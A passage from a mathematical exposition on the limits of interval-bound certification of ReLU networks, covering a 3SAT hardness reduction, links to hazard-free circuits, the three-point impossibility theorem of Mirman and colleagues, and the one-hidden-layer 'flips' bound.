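(X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₄).

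Each variable becomes an input xᵢ in [0, 1], and its negation becomes 1 − xᵢ. The rest of the network consists of three kinds of ramp. Wang and colleagues only prescribe ranges for their values, so that other activation functions can imitate them. With ReLUs, and with k clauses, the following choices work:

- t₁ is −0.2 up to 0.6 and 0.5 from 0.7 onwards. It acts on every literal.
- t₂ is −1 up to 0 and 1/k from 0.1 onwards. It acts on the sum of a clause's three t₁ values.
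- t₃ is 0 up to 0 and 1 from 0.5 onwards. It acts on the sum of all the t₂ values and gives the output.

Each ramp is linear between its two levels and takes two ReLUs, so a formula with k clauses gives a network with 8k + 2 ReLUs. The example has two clauses and 18 ReLUs.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | First clause: sum, then t₂ | Second clause: sum, then t₂ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
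| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, then 1/2 | −0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, then 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, then 1/2 | −0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.6, then −1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | −0.6, then −1 | −0.6, then −1 | −2 | 0 |

The input in the first row satisfies the formula. Any satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause, so each sum is at least 0.1 and each clause contributes 1/k. The total is therefore 1, and the output is 1.

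The unsatisfiable case is harder to prove because the network also accepts fractional inputs, which might produce a large output that no assignment produces. The ramp t₁ prevents this. A literal can raise its clause's sum above the minimum of −0.6 only if its value exceeds 0.6. The values of a variable and its negation add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.6. Some assignment therefore makes every literal above 0.6 true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment fails some clause, so none of that clause's literals is above 0.6. That clause contributes −1 and the others together contribute at most (k − 1)/k, so the total is negative and the output is 0 at every point of the cube.

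The smallest unsatisfiable example is "(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)". At x = 0.65, the first clause sums to 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and contributes 1/2. The second sums to −0.6 and contributes −1, so the output is 0.

At the centre of the cube every literal is 1/2 and the output is 0, so the minimum is always 0. If the formula is satisfiable, the range is [0, 1] and a range approximation must have b ≥ 1 − δ > 1/2. If it is unsatisfiable, the range is the single point 0 and b ≤ δ < 1/2. Comparing b with 1/2 therefore solves 3SAT. Interval analysis of this network cannot distinguish the two cases, because it gives [0, 1] on the whole cube for every formula, even when each ramp has exact interval bounds.

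For coNP, a new network subtracts the original output from 1. Its minimum is 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and 0 if it is satisfiable, so a good value of a shows whether the formula is unsatisfiable. Wang and colleagues instead build a separate network for formulas in which "or" joins clauses made with "and".

They describe the problem as Δ₂-intermediate, meaning it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP but lies within a class they call Δ₂. This class contains the questions that can be written both as "is there an x such that for all y …" and as "is there for every x a y such that …", where the final condition is quick to check. The range of f is [a, b] if there are x and y such that, for every z, f(x) = a, f(y) = b and a ≤ f(z) ≤ b. Because the condition on z does not involve x or y, the order can be reversed, which gives the second form. Membership in Δ₂ assumes inputs of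 finite precision and a network that runs in polynomial time, while the hardness results need neither assumption.

If coNP is not contained in NP, as most researchers believe, the range problem is strictly harder than 3SAT, but only slightly. For δ = 0.1, it can be solved by answering six questions, each of which is in NP. Three questions of the form "is there an x with f(x) ≥ c?" are enough to place the maximum in one of five intervals of length 0.2, and the midpoint of that interval is within 0.1 of the maximum. Three similar questions do the same for the minimum.

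Later results show that very restricted networks are hard too:

- With one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays below a threshold, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024).
- With a single input and four neurons per layer, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output stays within 1/8 of zero on [0, 1].
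- For width-4 networks applied repeatedly to their own output, estimating the worst-case output to within a constant below 1/4 is NP-hard, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves.
- A small number of inputs does not rescue exact or proportional estimates. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) rules out approximating a network's maximum within any factor in time ρ(d) × N^(o(d)), for d inputs and a problem of size N, whatever the function ρ. This assumes that 3SAT takes exponential time.

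The result for a single input is consistent with the 32,360 ReLUs in the first table because a deep, narrow network can oscillate exponentially often. Its Lipschitz constant is then huge, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine. If the Lipschitz constant is 1 and δ = 0.1, evaluating f at the centres of 5^m cells is enough. The range problem is hard only when the number of inputs or the steepness of the function can grow.

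### Building a certifiable network from a given one

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can turn every network f into a δ-interval approximation n of f with δ < 1/2. Such a procedure would have to write n down, so n would have polynomial size. One pass of interval analysis on n over the whole cube would then approximate the range of f closely enough to solve 3SAT. Wang and colleagues conclude that "there is no efficient construction of such a universal approximator", and that it is hard to construct a provably robust network even from a robust one.

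The first conclusion follows, given P ≠ NP. The second is too broad. Consider first a single box B on which f has the range [l, u]. The network

n(x) = u − R(u − l − R(f(x) − l))

clips f to this range. On B it equals f, and its interval is exactly [l, u]. By soundness, the interval for f on B contains [l, u], however loose it is, and the two nested ReLUs cut off the rest. Two extra ReLUs therefore give exact bounds on any one box, if l and u are known. All the difficulty is in finding these two numbers, which is the range problem again.

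The clip does little to tighten the bounds on other boxes. In the earlier example h1(x) = 1 − R(x) + R(x − 1), clipping to [0, 1] makes the bounds on [0, 2] exact, but on [1, 2], where h1 is always 0, it only shrinks the interval from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

For a finite list of data points, a robust classifier provides the missing knowledge. Suppose f has two labels and is known to be constant on the box of radius ε around each point, and that boxes with different labels are at least g > 0 apart. Evaluating f once at each point then gives the label of its whole box. The certifiable network has a bump for each positive point that is 1 on the point's box and falls to 0 within the distance g. It clips the sum of the bumps at 1 and subtracts 1/2. Interval analysis gives [1/2, 1/2] on every positive box and [−1/2, −1/2] on every negative one. This network is quick to write down and uses 10m − 3 ReLUs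 for each positive point, or 7,837 for a 28 × 28 image.

Such a network merely memorises the list and outputs −1/2 almost everywhere else. It agrees with f on the boxes already checked, but a classifier is meant to be correct and certifiable on new inputs. (Lower bounds on the size of networks that are robust on new inputs are a separate matter.) The theorem concerns preserving f on boxes whose ranges are unknown, which remains hard.

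The problem is still hard on small boxes, because a network can stretch a box of radius ε to the unit cube before applying the formula network. This makes the function 1/(2ε) times steeper. The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works for every network, including those that encode difficult formulas, but leaves open whether trained networks are easier.

### When size itself is the obstacle

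A network can be hard to find even if it is small. If a formula is unsatisfiable, its network is 0 everywhere, and the constant 0 can replace it with exact bounds and no ReLUs. This replacement is hard to find only because it is hard to determine that the formula is unsatisfiable. Wang and colleagues' theorem is therefore consistent with every small network having a small certifiable counterpart.

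Making the formula part of the input rules this out, under a standard assumption. With m variables, there are K = 4m(m − 1)(m − 2)/3 possible clauses on three different variables. One network F can take m inputs for the variables and K more that act as switches, one for each clause. If a switch is 0, the network adds 3 to that clause's sum, so the clause counts as satisfied. Each setting of the switches selects a formula, so F covers all the formulas with at most 8K + 2 ReLUs.

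Let n be a δ-interval approximation of F with δ < 1/2. We can test a formula by fixing the switches, letting the variables range over [0, 1], and running interval analysis on n. If n had polynomial size and weights with polynomially many digits, then a single network for each m would solve 3SAT quickly for all formulas with m variables. Complexity theorists regard this as almost as implausible as P = NP. If they are right, no such networks exist. The same argument applies if we require good bounds only on boxes of one radius ε < 1/4, because ramps in front of F can stretch the interval from 1/2 − ε to 1/2 + ε over [0, 1] for each variable and round each switch to 0 or 1.

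A similar argument appears in *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues, 2017), which studies digital circuits whose wires carry 0, 1 or a third value u, for "undetermined". A gate outputs u only if its result depends on the undetermined inputs. A circuit has a hazard if it outputs u even though every way of replacing the u's in its input with bits gives the same answer. This is interval analysis with only three intervals, [0, 0], [1, 1] and [0, 1], and a hazard is a loss of precision.

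The standard example is a selector, which outputs x if s = 0 and y if s = 1. The formula "(x and not s) or (y and s)" has a hazard at x = y = 1 when s is undetermined. Adding "or (x and y)" removes the hazard and raises the number of gates from four to six. The added term serves the same purpose as the bump for a large grid box, which covers several cells at once. Huffman proved in 1957 that every Boolean function has a hazard-free circuit, a counterpart to the theorem of Baader and colleagues.

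Ikenmeyer and colleagues showed that for monotone functions, whose output never switches from 1 to 0 when an input switches from 0 to 1, the smallest hazard-free circuit is exactly as large as the smallest circuit without "not" gates. Results about circuits without "not" gates then imply that some functions of n² bits have circuits of polynomial size but no hazard-free circuit smaller than about 2^(c·n^(1/3)), for a constant c > 0. This bound does not depend on any unproven assumption.

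The idea carries over to ReLU networks. Store the interval of each neuron as two numbers, its upper end U and the negative of its lower end, Q. Interval analysis then follows these rules:

- A weight w ≥ 0 adds wU to the next neuron's U and wQ to its Q.
- A weight w < 0 adds |w|Q to the next neuron's U and |w|U to its Q.
- The ReLU replaces U with R(U) and Q with min(Q, 0).

Biases only add constants. No step's output decreases when its inputs increase, even if the network has negative weights. On a box that runs from 0 to yᵢ in each coordinate i, the starting values are U = yᵢ and Q = 0. The network's upper bound is therefore a function of y that one can compute using only non-decreasing steps, about twice as many as the network itself needs. For h1 this function is 1 + R(y − 1), which equals 2 at y = 2, the same upper end as before on [0, 2].

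Suppose the target is a function h on the unit cube that never decreases in any input. Its maximum on the box from 0 to y is h(y). If n is a δ-interval approximation of h, the non-decreasing steps compute h(y) with an error of at most δ. So the smallest certifiable network for h is at least about half as large as the smallest computation of h that uses only non-decreasing steps.

For some functions such a computation has to be very large. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) proves this using a function of graphs due to Éva Tardos. The function is 1 if a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to each other, and 0 if the graph can be coloured with k − 1 colours so that joined vertices differ. It has Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The paper extends it from bits to the unit cube by letting h(x) be the probability that the function is 1 when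 each bit i is independently 1 with probability xᵢ. Networks of threshold units with non-negative weights need at least e^(d^α) neurons to approximate h with an error below 1/2, where d is the number of inputs and α > 0 is a constant. If the weights can have either sign, polynomially many neurons are enough for any fixed error.

The argument for ReLU networks takes two further steps. For the lower bound, Pudlák proved in 1997 that an exponential lower bound for telling these two kinds of graph apart also holds for computations that may use any non-decreasing operation on pairs of real numbers, which covers the rules for U and Q. For the upper bound, an ordinary ReLU network can average many copies of the circuit, each of which uses steep ramps to compare the inputs with its own random thresholds. If the ramps for an input do not overlap, that input can fall on a ramp in only one copy. At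 most d copies then receive a value other than 0 or 1, and with enough copies their effect on the average is negligible.

Together these facts imply, unconditionally, that for every δ < 1/2, any ReLU network that is a δ-interval approximation of h has exponential size. Ordinary ReLU networks of polynomial size approximate h with any fixed accuracy, so the exponential size is due only to the demand for good interval bounds.

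The argument uses boxes with unequal sides, where some sides are a single point and others span the full range from 0 to 1. It fails if only boxes with equal sides matter, because moving such a box upwards also raises its lower ends, and Q then falls as U rises. The bound based on the hardness of 3SAT still applies to certification at a single radius.

The increase in size is smaller when few inputs are uncertain. Ikenmeyer and colleagues convert any circuit into one that has no hazards with up to k uncertain inputs, and for fixed k the new circuit is only polynomially larger. For a given set of k inputs, they make 2^k copies of the circuit, one for each setting of these bits, and choose between the copies with hazard-free selectors. If a perturbation may change every pixel of an image, all the inputs are uncertain, and this method produces a circuit whose size is exponential in the number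 of pixels.

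## Why exact interval certification fails on three points

The approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues allows any error δ above zero, but not δ = 0. In 2021 Mirman and colleagues proved that δ = 0 is out of reach, using three points on a line: −2 and 2 with a negative label, and 0 with a positive one. The closest points are 2 apart, so the boxes around them touch when their radius reaches 1. At every radius below 1, a network can be robust at all three points. However, no ReLU network has interval bounds that prove this for every radius below 1, whatever its depth, width or layout. (Half the closest distance is 1, so in this example the perturbation radius ε and the relative radius α are the same number.)

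### Robust networks with weak certificates

A network that is robust on these points is easy to find. For any finite set of labelled points on the line, Mirman and colleagues add a hat of height 1 at each positive point and subtract a hat of the same shape at each negative point. Each hat falls to 0 at a distance equal to the smallest gap between points. Less than half that gap away from a data point, the point's own hat is above 1/2 and at most one other hat is non-zero, with a value below 1/2, so the sum has the right sign. Each hat takes three ReLUs, all in one hidden layer.

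For the three points, the sum of hats equals 1 − |x| on [−2, 2] and stays negative out to ±4. It is positive only between −1 and 1, so its true robustness radius at 0 is 1. For r < 1, interval analysis of its nine ReLUs on the box [−r, r] gives the output bounds [1 − 4r, 1 + 2r], which certify the point 0 only when r < 1/4.

A smaller network computes 1 − |x| on the whole line:

t(x) = 1 − R(x) − R(−x)

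On [−r, r] its interval is [1 − 2r, 1], so the certified radius at 0 rises to 1/2. Other networks have a larger certified radius at 0, but none reaches 1.

### Boxes strictly inside other boxes

For a set S, hull(S) is the smallest box containing S. Suppose a network n outputs the same value y at every point of a set N. By soundness, n#(hull(N)) contains y. Mirman and colleagues prove that n# also gives an interval containing y for some strictly smaller box, even if n never outputs y on that box.

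"Strictly smaller" needs a careful definition. A box A is a relative subset of a box B if, in every coordinate, the side of A lies strictly between the two ends of the side of B. The one exception is a side of B that is a single point, where A must have the same single point. For example, [0.1, 0.9] × {3} is a relative subset of [0, 1] × {3}, but [0, 0.9] × {3} is not. (The one-dimensional formula in the paper has the two intervals the wrong way round.)

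The exception is needed because a hidden ReLU can output 0 for every input under consideration. The box of hidden values is then flat in that coordinate and has no interior in the ordinary sense, but the proof still requires smaller boxes inside it.

Three properties of relative subsets do most of the work:

- The midpoint of a box is always a relative subset of it.
- If A is a relative subset of B and A′ of B′, then A × A′ is a relative subset of B × B′.
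- If A and A′ are both relative subsets of B, so is hull(A ∪ A′).

A relative subset of one set need not be a relative subset of every larger set. For example, {0} is a relative subset of itself but not of [0, 1].

### The inversion lemma

The main theorem relies on a lemma that works backwards from an output box to an input box. Let X be a non-empty, closed and bounded set of inputs, and let the box Y be a relative subset of hull(n(X)). Then hull(X) has a relative subset X′ such that n#(X′) contains Y. In other words, interval analysis can cover any box strictly inside the hull of the outputs by starting from some box strictly inside the hull of the inputs.

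Mirman and colleagues prove this by induction over the seven operations that make up a network: constants, scaling by a non-zero number, ReLU, addition, copying, running two networks side by side, and feeding one network's output into another. Convolutions and residual connections break down into the same operations, so the result covers networks of any shape.

Copying sends x to (x, x), and the hull of the outputs is the square hull(X) × hull(X). So Y can be a box Y₁ × Y₂ away from the diagonal, as long as Y₁ and Y₂ are relative subsets of hull(X). The lemma takes X′ = hull(Y₁ ∪ Y₂), which is again a relative subset of hull(X). Interval analysis copies X′ to X′ × X′, which contains Y₁ × Y₂. For example, Y may be the single pair (½, −½), which copying never produces. Then X′ = [−½, ½], and X′ × X′ contains the pair.

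Addition sends a pair (x₁, x₂) to x₁ + x₂. Let hull(X) be [a, b] × [c, d]. There are two cases.

If every pair in X has the same sum y, then Y is the single point y. When x₁ is lowest in X, x₂ is highest, so a + d = y, and likewise b + c = y. The midpoint of hull(X) therefore also has sum y, and the lemma takes X′ to be that midpoint.

Otherwise Y is an interval [p, q] with a + c < p ≤ q < b + d. Along the straight line from the lowest corner (a, c) to the highest corner (b, d), the sum of the coordinates rises steadily from a + c to b + d, so it reaches p and q at fractions t₁ ≤ t₂ of the way, both strictly between 0 and 1. Let X′ be the box whose lowest and highest corners are these two points. It is a relative subset of hull(X), and adding its sides gives exactly [p, q]. For example, if hull(X) = [0, 1] × [0, 3] and Y = [1, 3], then t₁ = 1/4, t₂ = 3/4, and X′ = [1/4, 3/4] × [3/4, 9/4].

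The remaining cases are short. For a ReLU on inputs with hull [a, b], if b ≤ 0 then Y = {0} and the midpoint of [a, b] works. If b > 0 and a < b, then Y lies strictly between R(a) and b, so it contains only positive numbers, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and X′ = Y works. If a = b there is nothing to prove. For scaling by c, X′ = Y/c works, and for a constant, the midpoint works. For networks side by side, the lemma applies to each separately. When h feeds into g, the lemma for g gives a box of hidden values, and the lemma for h then gives a box of inputs whose output under h covers that box.

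### The main theorem

Suppose a ReLU network n outputs y on every input in a non-empty, closed and bounded set N. Then, by the theorem, hull(N) has a relative subset M that is a box and for which n#(M) contains y.

The proof is another induction over the same operations:

- Copying: only one input gives a particular output (y₁, y₁), so N is a single point and M = N.
- Addition: N consists of pairs with the same sum y. The midpoint of hull(N) has that sum too, by the calculation above, so M is the midpoint.
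- ReLU: if y > 0, N is a single point. If y = 0, every point of N is at most 0, and so is the midpoint of its hull.
- Scaling: N is a single point.
- Constants: every input gives y, so the midpoint works.
- Side by side: the theorem gives a box for each network, and M is their product.

In each of these basic cases, M could contain a point where the network actually outputs y. Precision is lost only when one network h feeds into another network g. The set h(N) consists of hidden values on which g always outputs y, so the theorem for g gives a relative subset M′ of hull(h(N)) with y in g#(M′). By the inversion lemma, hull(N) has a relative subset M such that h#(M) contains M′. Then g#(M′) lies inside g#(h#(M)) = n#(M), so y is in n#(M). However, M′ may consist of hidden values that h never produces.

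The network t(x) = 1 − R(x) − R(−x) is an example. It outputs 0 at −1 and 1, so N = {−1, 1}. Its two ReLUs map −1 to (0, 1) and 1 to (1, 0). The hull of these two pairs is the unit square. Its midpoint (½, ½) also gives output 0, since the coordinates sum to 1. But no input x produces (½, ½), because one of R(x) and R(−x) is always zero.

We now run the analysis backwards. Both ReLU inputs must be ½, so one copy of x must be ½ and the other −½. The smallest interval containing both values is M = [−½, ½], which lies strictly inside [−1, 1]. Interval analysis on M gives [0, 1], although t is at least ½ on all of M.

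### What follows for the three points

Suppose the interval bounds of n certify all three points at every radius below 1. Then n is positive on (−1, 1) and negative on (−3, −1) and (1, 3). Since n is continuous, n(−1) = n(1) = 0.

Applying the theorem with N = {−1, 1} and y = 0 gives a box [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose output interval n#([a, b]) contains 0. If ε is the larger of |a| and |b|, then ε < 1 and [a, b] lies inside [−ε, ε]. The output interval of a box contains the output interval of every box inside it, so n#([−ε, ε]) also contains 0. Interval analysis therefore does not certify the point 0 at radius ε, which contradicts the assumption.

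A similar argument applies to every network that merely labels the three points correctly. Let p be the network's last zero before the point 0 and q its first zero after it. The network is positive between p and q, but for some box strictly between them, interval analysis gives an output interval that contains 0. If we enlarge this box to include the point 0, still between p and q, the output interval still contains 0. So for each such network there is a box around the middle point on which a complete verifier succeeds and interval analysis fails.

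Exact interval certification also fails for networks with more than one input. If three points in m dimensions lie along one axis, with the same spacing and labels as in the one-dimensional case, then fixing the other inputs gives a one-input network, for which certification fails. Interval analysis over the full boxes gives output intervals at least as wide, so certification still fails.

Two points can always be certified. Subtracting the midpoint value from the coordinate in which they differ most gives a linear function that, with its sign chosen to match the labels, is exact under interval analysis and certifies both points at every radius up to half their distance. On the line, certification fails only if the labels switch and then switch back.

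### Any radius short of 1

The impossibility depends on the order of the quantifiers. No single network works for all radii below 1, but for each radius below 1 some network works. Choose a number a with 0 ≤ a < 1, let s = 1/(1 − a), and define

n(x) = 1 − R(s(x − a)) − R(s(−x − a)).

This function equals 1 between −a and a and falls with slope s on both sides, reaching 0 at −1 and 1. Its true radius at 0 is therefore 1 for every a.

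On [−r, r] with r ≥ a, each ReLU has the interval [0, s(r − a)], so

n#([−r, r]) = [1 − 2s(r − a), 1].

The true minimum is 1 − s(r − a). Interval analysis subtracts the drop twice, as if x could be at both ends of the box. The lower end is positive as long as r < a + 1/(2s). Since a = 1 − 1/s, the certified radius at 0 is

1 − 1/(2s).

This is 0.5 for s = 1 (where n is the network t) and 0.95 for s = 10. The outer points cause no difficulty. On [2 − r, 2 + r] with r < 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first never decreases, so the interval is exact and negative. The same holds around −2 by symmetry.

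Raising s does not reduce the worst error. On the full box [−1, 1] the interval is [−1, 1] for every s, while the true range is [0, 1]. A larger s only confines the error to larger radii. For any relative radius α < 1, any s larger than 1/(2(1 − α)) certifies all three points at α.

Steep weights are not the only way to pay. The idea of slicing the range of the function, from the approximation theorem, works here too. For a whole number K, let aₖ = (k − 1)/K and define

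t_K(x) = [sum over k = 1, …, K of R(1/K − R(x − aₖ) − R(−x − aₖ))] − R(x − 1) − R(−x − 1).

Each term in the sum is a slice of height 1/K, and t_K(x) = 1 − |x| for every real x. The network has 3K + 2 ReLUs, and all its weights are 1 or −1. On a box inside [−1, 1], at most one slice has an inexact interval, because the outer ReLU of every other slice cuts off the excess, so the output interval is at most 1/(2K) too wide. The certified radius at 0 is 1 − 1/(2K).

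| Network | ReLUs | Largest weight | True radius at 0 | Certified radius at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hats | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| n with s = 1 (the network t) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| n with s = 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| n with s = 100 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.995 |
| t_K with K = 10 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The two theorems are consistent because the impossibility theorem rules out only a network with δ = 0. For example, the networks t_K all compute the same function, and on [−1, 1] each t_K is a δ-interval approximation of it with δ = 1/(2K), which can be made as small as desired by increasing K.

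The impossibility also depends on the exact positions of the points. Consider the lopsided network

m(x) = 1 − R(−x) − R(10(x − 1)),

which has its zeros at −1 and 1.1. On [−r, r] with r < 1, the second ReLU is always 0, so the interval is [1 − r, 1] and m is certified at 0 for every radius below 1. The same is true at −2. Only the point 2 suffers, with a certified radius of 0.9. If we move that point from 2 to 2.1, the closest distance in the data is still 2, and interval analysis certifies all three points at every radius below 1. The contradiction on the line needs a middle point whose neighbours on both sides are exactly as close as any two points in the data.

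### Which functions allow precise analysis

A network with precise interval analysis can represent a CPWL function on a closed interval if and only if the function is monotone, meaning it never decreases or never increases.

Baader and colleagues, in their study of convex relaxations, prove the "if" part with two-ReLU steps. The step

φ(x) = β − R(β − (β/(x₁ − x₀)) R(x − x₀))

is 0 up to x₀, rises linearly to β at x₁, and stays there. Its interval bounds are exact, for the same reason as those of the network h2 earlier. To build an increasing function f, start with its value at the left end and add one step for each linear piece, with β equal to the rise over that piece. All the steps reach their minimum on a box at its left end and their maximum at its right end. The sum of their intervals on [l, u] is therefore exactly [f(l), f(u)]. A decreasing function is the negative of an increasing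 one.

Suppose f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, and then to 3 at x = 3. The usual network with one hidden layer is 2R(x) − 1.5R(x − 1). On [0.5, 2] its interval is [1, 4] − [0, 1.5] = [−0.5, 4]. The two steps are

2 − R(2 − 2R(x)) and 1 − R(1 − ½R(x − 1)),

with the intervals [1, 2] and [0, 0.5] on the same box. Their sum is [1, 2.5], which is the true range.

The "only if" part follows from the theorem of Mirman and colleagues. If f is not monotone, it rises and then falls somewhere, or the reverse. So there are points p < q with f(p) = f(q) = y such that f is, say, above y everywhere between them. By the theorem, every network for f has a box strictly between p and q whose interval contains y, although f never equals y there. The simplest example is |x|, with p = −1 and q = 1.

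With two inputs, monotonicity does not guarantee that a function can be certified exactly. The function max(x₁, x₂) never decreases in either input and equals 1 at both (0, 1) and (1, 0). The smallest box containing these points is the unit square. By the theorem, for any network that computes max, there is a box strictly inside the square where interval analysis gives an output interval containing 1, although the maximum on that box is below 1. Baader and colleagues show that tighter relaxations that treat each neuron separately also fail to analyze max exactly. The sum x₁ + x₂ also equals 1 at both points, but interval analysis of it is exact. The difference is that the sum equals 1 at the midpoint (½, ½) as well.

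### The phrase "non-invertible"

*The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), the journal version of the paper, states the result more broadly. Its abstract says that "non-invertible functions can not be built such that interval analysis is precise everywhere". Taken literally, this is false. A function is invertible only if different inputs always give different outputs, so the ReLU, which sends every negative number to 0, is not invertible. Yet a single ReLU is a network, and its interval rule is exact on every box. Constants, the sum x₁ + x₂ and all the flat-ended steps above are also non-invertible and analysed exactly.

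The theorem supports a narrower statement. If f has a network with precise interval analysis and takes the value y on a set N, then f must also take the value y somewhere in a box strictly inside hull(N). The ReLU repeats the value 0 but passes this test because it is 0 everywhere between two negative numbers. The function |x| fails because it leaves the value 1 after x = −1 and returns to it only at x = 1.

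Later papers use a slightly different phrase. Baader and colleagues write that no network has exact interval analysis for a function with "points of non-invertibility", and give x = 0 for |x| as the example. The phrase suits a turning point like this one, but a reader could also apply it to every negative input of a ReLU. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) repeats the phrase and adds that IBP cannot "precisely approximate" such functions. "Precisely" has to mean "exactly" here, since the networks t_K approximate 1 − |x| with arbitrarily small interval errors.

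### Does this explain the accuracy gap?

Mirman and colleagues believe their theorem explains the "provable training gap". When they wrote, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.5%, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. They described the theorem as a strong negative answer to whether networks exist that interval analysis can prove correct, and concluded that the lost precision "can not be regained, no matter the network".

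The main objection is that certified accuracy is measured at one fixed radius, while the theorem concerns all radii up to the limit at once. For a finite set of points and a relative radius α < 1, the boxes around points with different labels are a positive distance apart, so the network of bumps described earlier certifies them all. The theorem therefore doesn't lower the best possible certified accuracy on any finite test set at any α below 1. The "paradox" in the journal version's abstract, that simple datasets can be classified robustly but not provably so, holds only if "robustly" means at every radius up to half the closest distance. At α = 0.95, two ReLUs are enough to certify the three points.

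Even at the limit, the argument relies on real numbers, where a continuous function has to pass through 0 where two boxes meet. Hwang and colleagues point out that a computer has only finitely many inputs, and that exact bounds are possible in that setting.

The best defence of the theorem comes from Baader and colleagues, who argue that exact results matter because approximate ones need ever wider networks as the error shrinks, and because training with IBP works poorly on networks of realistic size. On the three points, the weights of n, or the number of ReLUs in t_K, do grow in proportion to 1/(1 − α), but they stay small unless α is close to 1. At any α below 0.5, the plain network t already certifies all three points.

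A theorem that explains a gap at a fixed radius would have to show that certification at that radius is impossible, or that it requires networks too large or too steep to train. The three-point theorem shows neither. Mirman and colleagues proved that certification at a fixed radius can be impossible, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

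## The limit on networks with one hidden layer

The impossibility on three points holds at every depth, but it rules out only certification at all radii up to the limit. Mirman and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single fixed radius, for networks with one hidden layer. Its dataset, which they call "flips", consists of the numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate starting from negative at 2. The closest points are 2 apart, so the perturbation radius ε and the relative radius α are again equal.

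A network n certifies k flips at radius α if, at each of the first k points c, n(c) equals the label (1 or −1) and every number in n#([c − α, c + α]) has the same sign as the label. According to the theorem, for any α with 0 < α ≤ 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer, however wide, certifies ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more flips. At α = 0.1, no such network certifies 25 or more flips.

### Why the slopes pile up

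A network with one hidden layer can easily compute a zigzag through all the flips:

f(x) = −1 + R(x − 2) − 2R(x − 4) + 2R(x − 6) − 2R(x − 8) + …

The slope of f is 1 or −1 between flips. At each flip, a new ReLU reverses the direction, and all the earlier ReLUs stay active. The ReLUs' slopes cancel in f, but the interval rules add their absolute values.

With α = 0.1, the true range of f around every positive flip is [0.9, 1]. Interval analysis gives [0.7, 1.1] around 4, [0.3, 1.5] around 8 and [−0.1, 1.9] around 12. Six ReLUs affect the interval around 12. The one from the first flip adds 0.1 of uncertainty in each direction, the next four add 0.2 each, and the one that switches on at 12 can lower the result by another 0.2. The lower end is therefore 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and certification fails.

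### The proof

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU contributes a term M·R(Nx + b) to the output. The term is 0 on one side of its kink and has a slope of size |MN|, its steepness, on the other. The ReLU faces right if it is active to the right of its kink, and left otherwise. A_R(x) is the total steepness of the right-facing ReLUs active at x, and A_L(x) is the same total for the left-facing ones. Mirman and colleagues call these totals imprecision contributions. A_R never decreases as x moves right, and A_L never decreases as x moves left.

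Their end-neuron lemma shows that if a network outputs the right values on ⌈κ⌉ + 5 flips, then the steepness is greater than κ at one end of the data, either A_L at the first flip or A_R at the last flip. They prove this by induction, adding two flips at a time.

A direct count gives slightly more. Between two neighbouring flips, f changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so its slope has absolute value at least 1 somewhere in the gap, and the sign of that slope alternates from gap to gap. Each sign change requires kinks with a total steepness of at least 2. With k flips there are k − 1 gaps and k − 2 sign changes, so the kinks between the first and last flips have a total steepness of at least 2(k − 2). Every right-facing ReLU among them is active at the last flip, and every left-facing one is active at the first. The active ReLUs at one of these two flips therefore have a total steepness of at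 least k − 2.

Mirman and colleagues then compare the width of the output interval at this flip with the value of f at the ends of the box. This step has a gap as printed, because they state the lemma for ReLUs active on the whole box, but its proof ends with a bound for ReLUs active on any part of it, whose total can be much larger.

The theorem is still true, and a shorter argument proves it. Suppose the flip c is positive, so f(c) = 1. (For a negative flip, reverse the signs.) The lower end of the output interval is the sum of the terms' lowest values. Each term's lowest value is at most its value at c, and for a ReLU that is active on the whole box, it is lower by α times the ReLU's steepness. If the total steepness of these ReLUs is S, the lower end is at most 1 − αS.

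To bound S from below, we need only the kinks between the second flip and the second-to-last. They lie outside the boxes around the first and last flips, so each of their ReLUs is active throughout one of those boxes. The function changes direction k − 4 times between these kinks, so the total steepness of these ReLUs is at least 2(k − 4). At least half of this total is active at one end, which gives S ≥ k − 4 there. Certification then requires α(k − 4) < 1, so it is impossible when k ≥ 4 + 1/α. This threshold is at most ⌈2/α⌉ + 5.

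This bound is close to the best possible. A network does better if each ReLU is active on the side away from the middle flip, so that half of the steepness accumulates at each end. For an odd number k ≥ 5 of flips, the zigzag built this way is certified exactly when α < 1/(k − 2).

| Radius α | Ruled out by the theorem | Ruled out by the direct count | Certified by some network |
|---|---|---|---|
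| 1 | 7 flips | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 205 | 104 | 101 |

In the first row, α = 1, so the boxes around neighbouring flips share an endpoint. The output there would have to be both positive and negative, so no function can satisfy the condition even for two flips.

### Outputs of different sizes

The theorem depends on the requirement that the outputs at the flips are exactly 1 and −1. A classifier with two labels needs only the right sign, and with that weaker requirement the limit disappears for every α below 1. For α = 0.5, take

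f(x) = −1 + 8R(x − 2.5) − 64R(x − 4.5) + 512R(x − 6.5) − …

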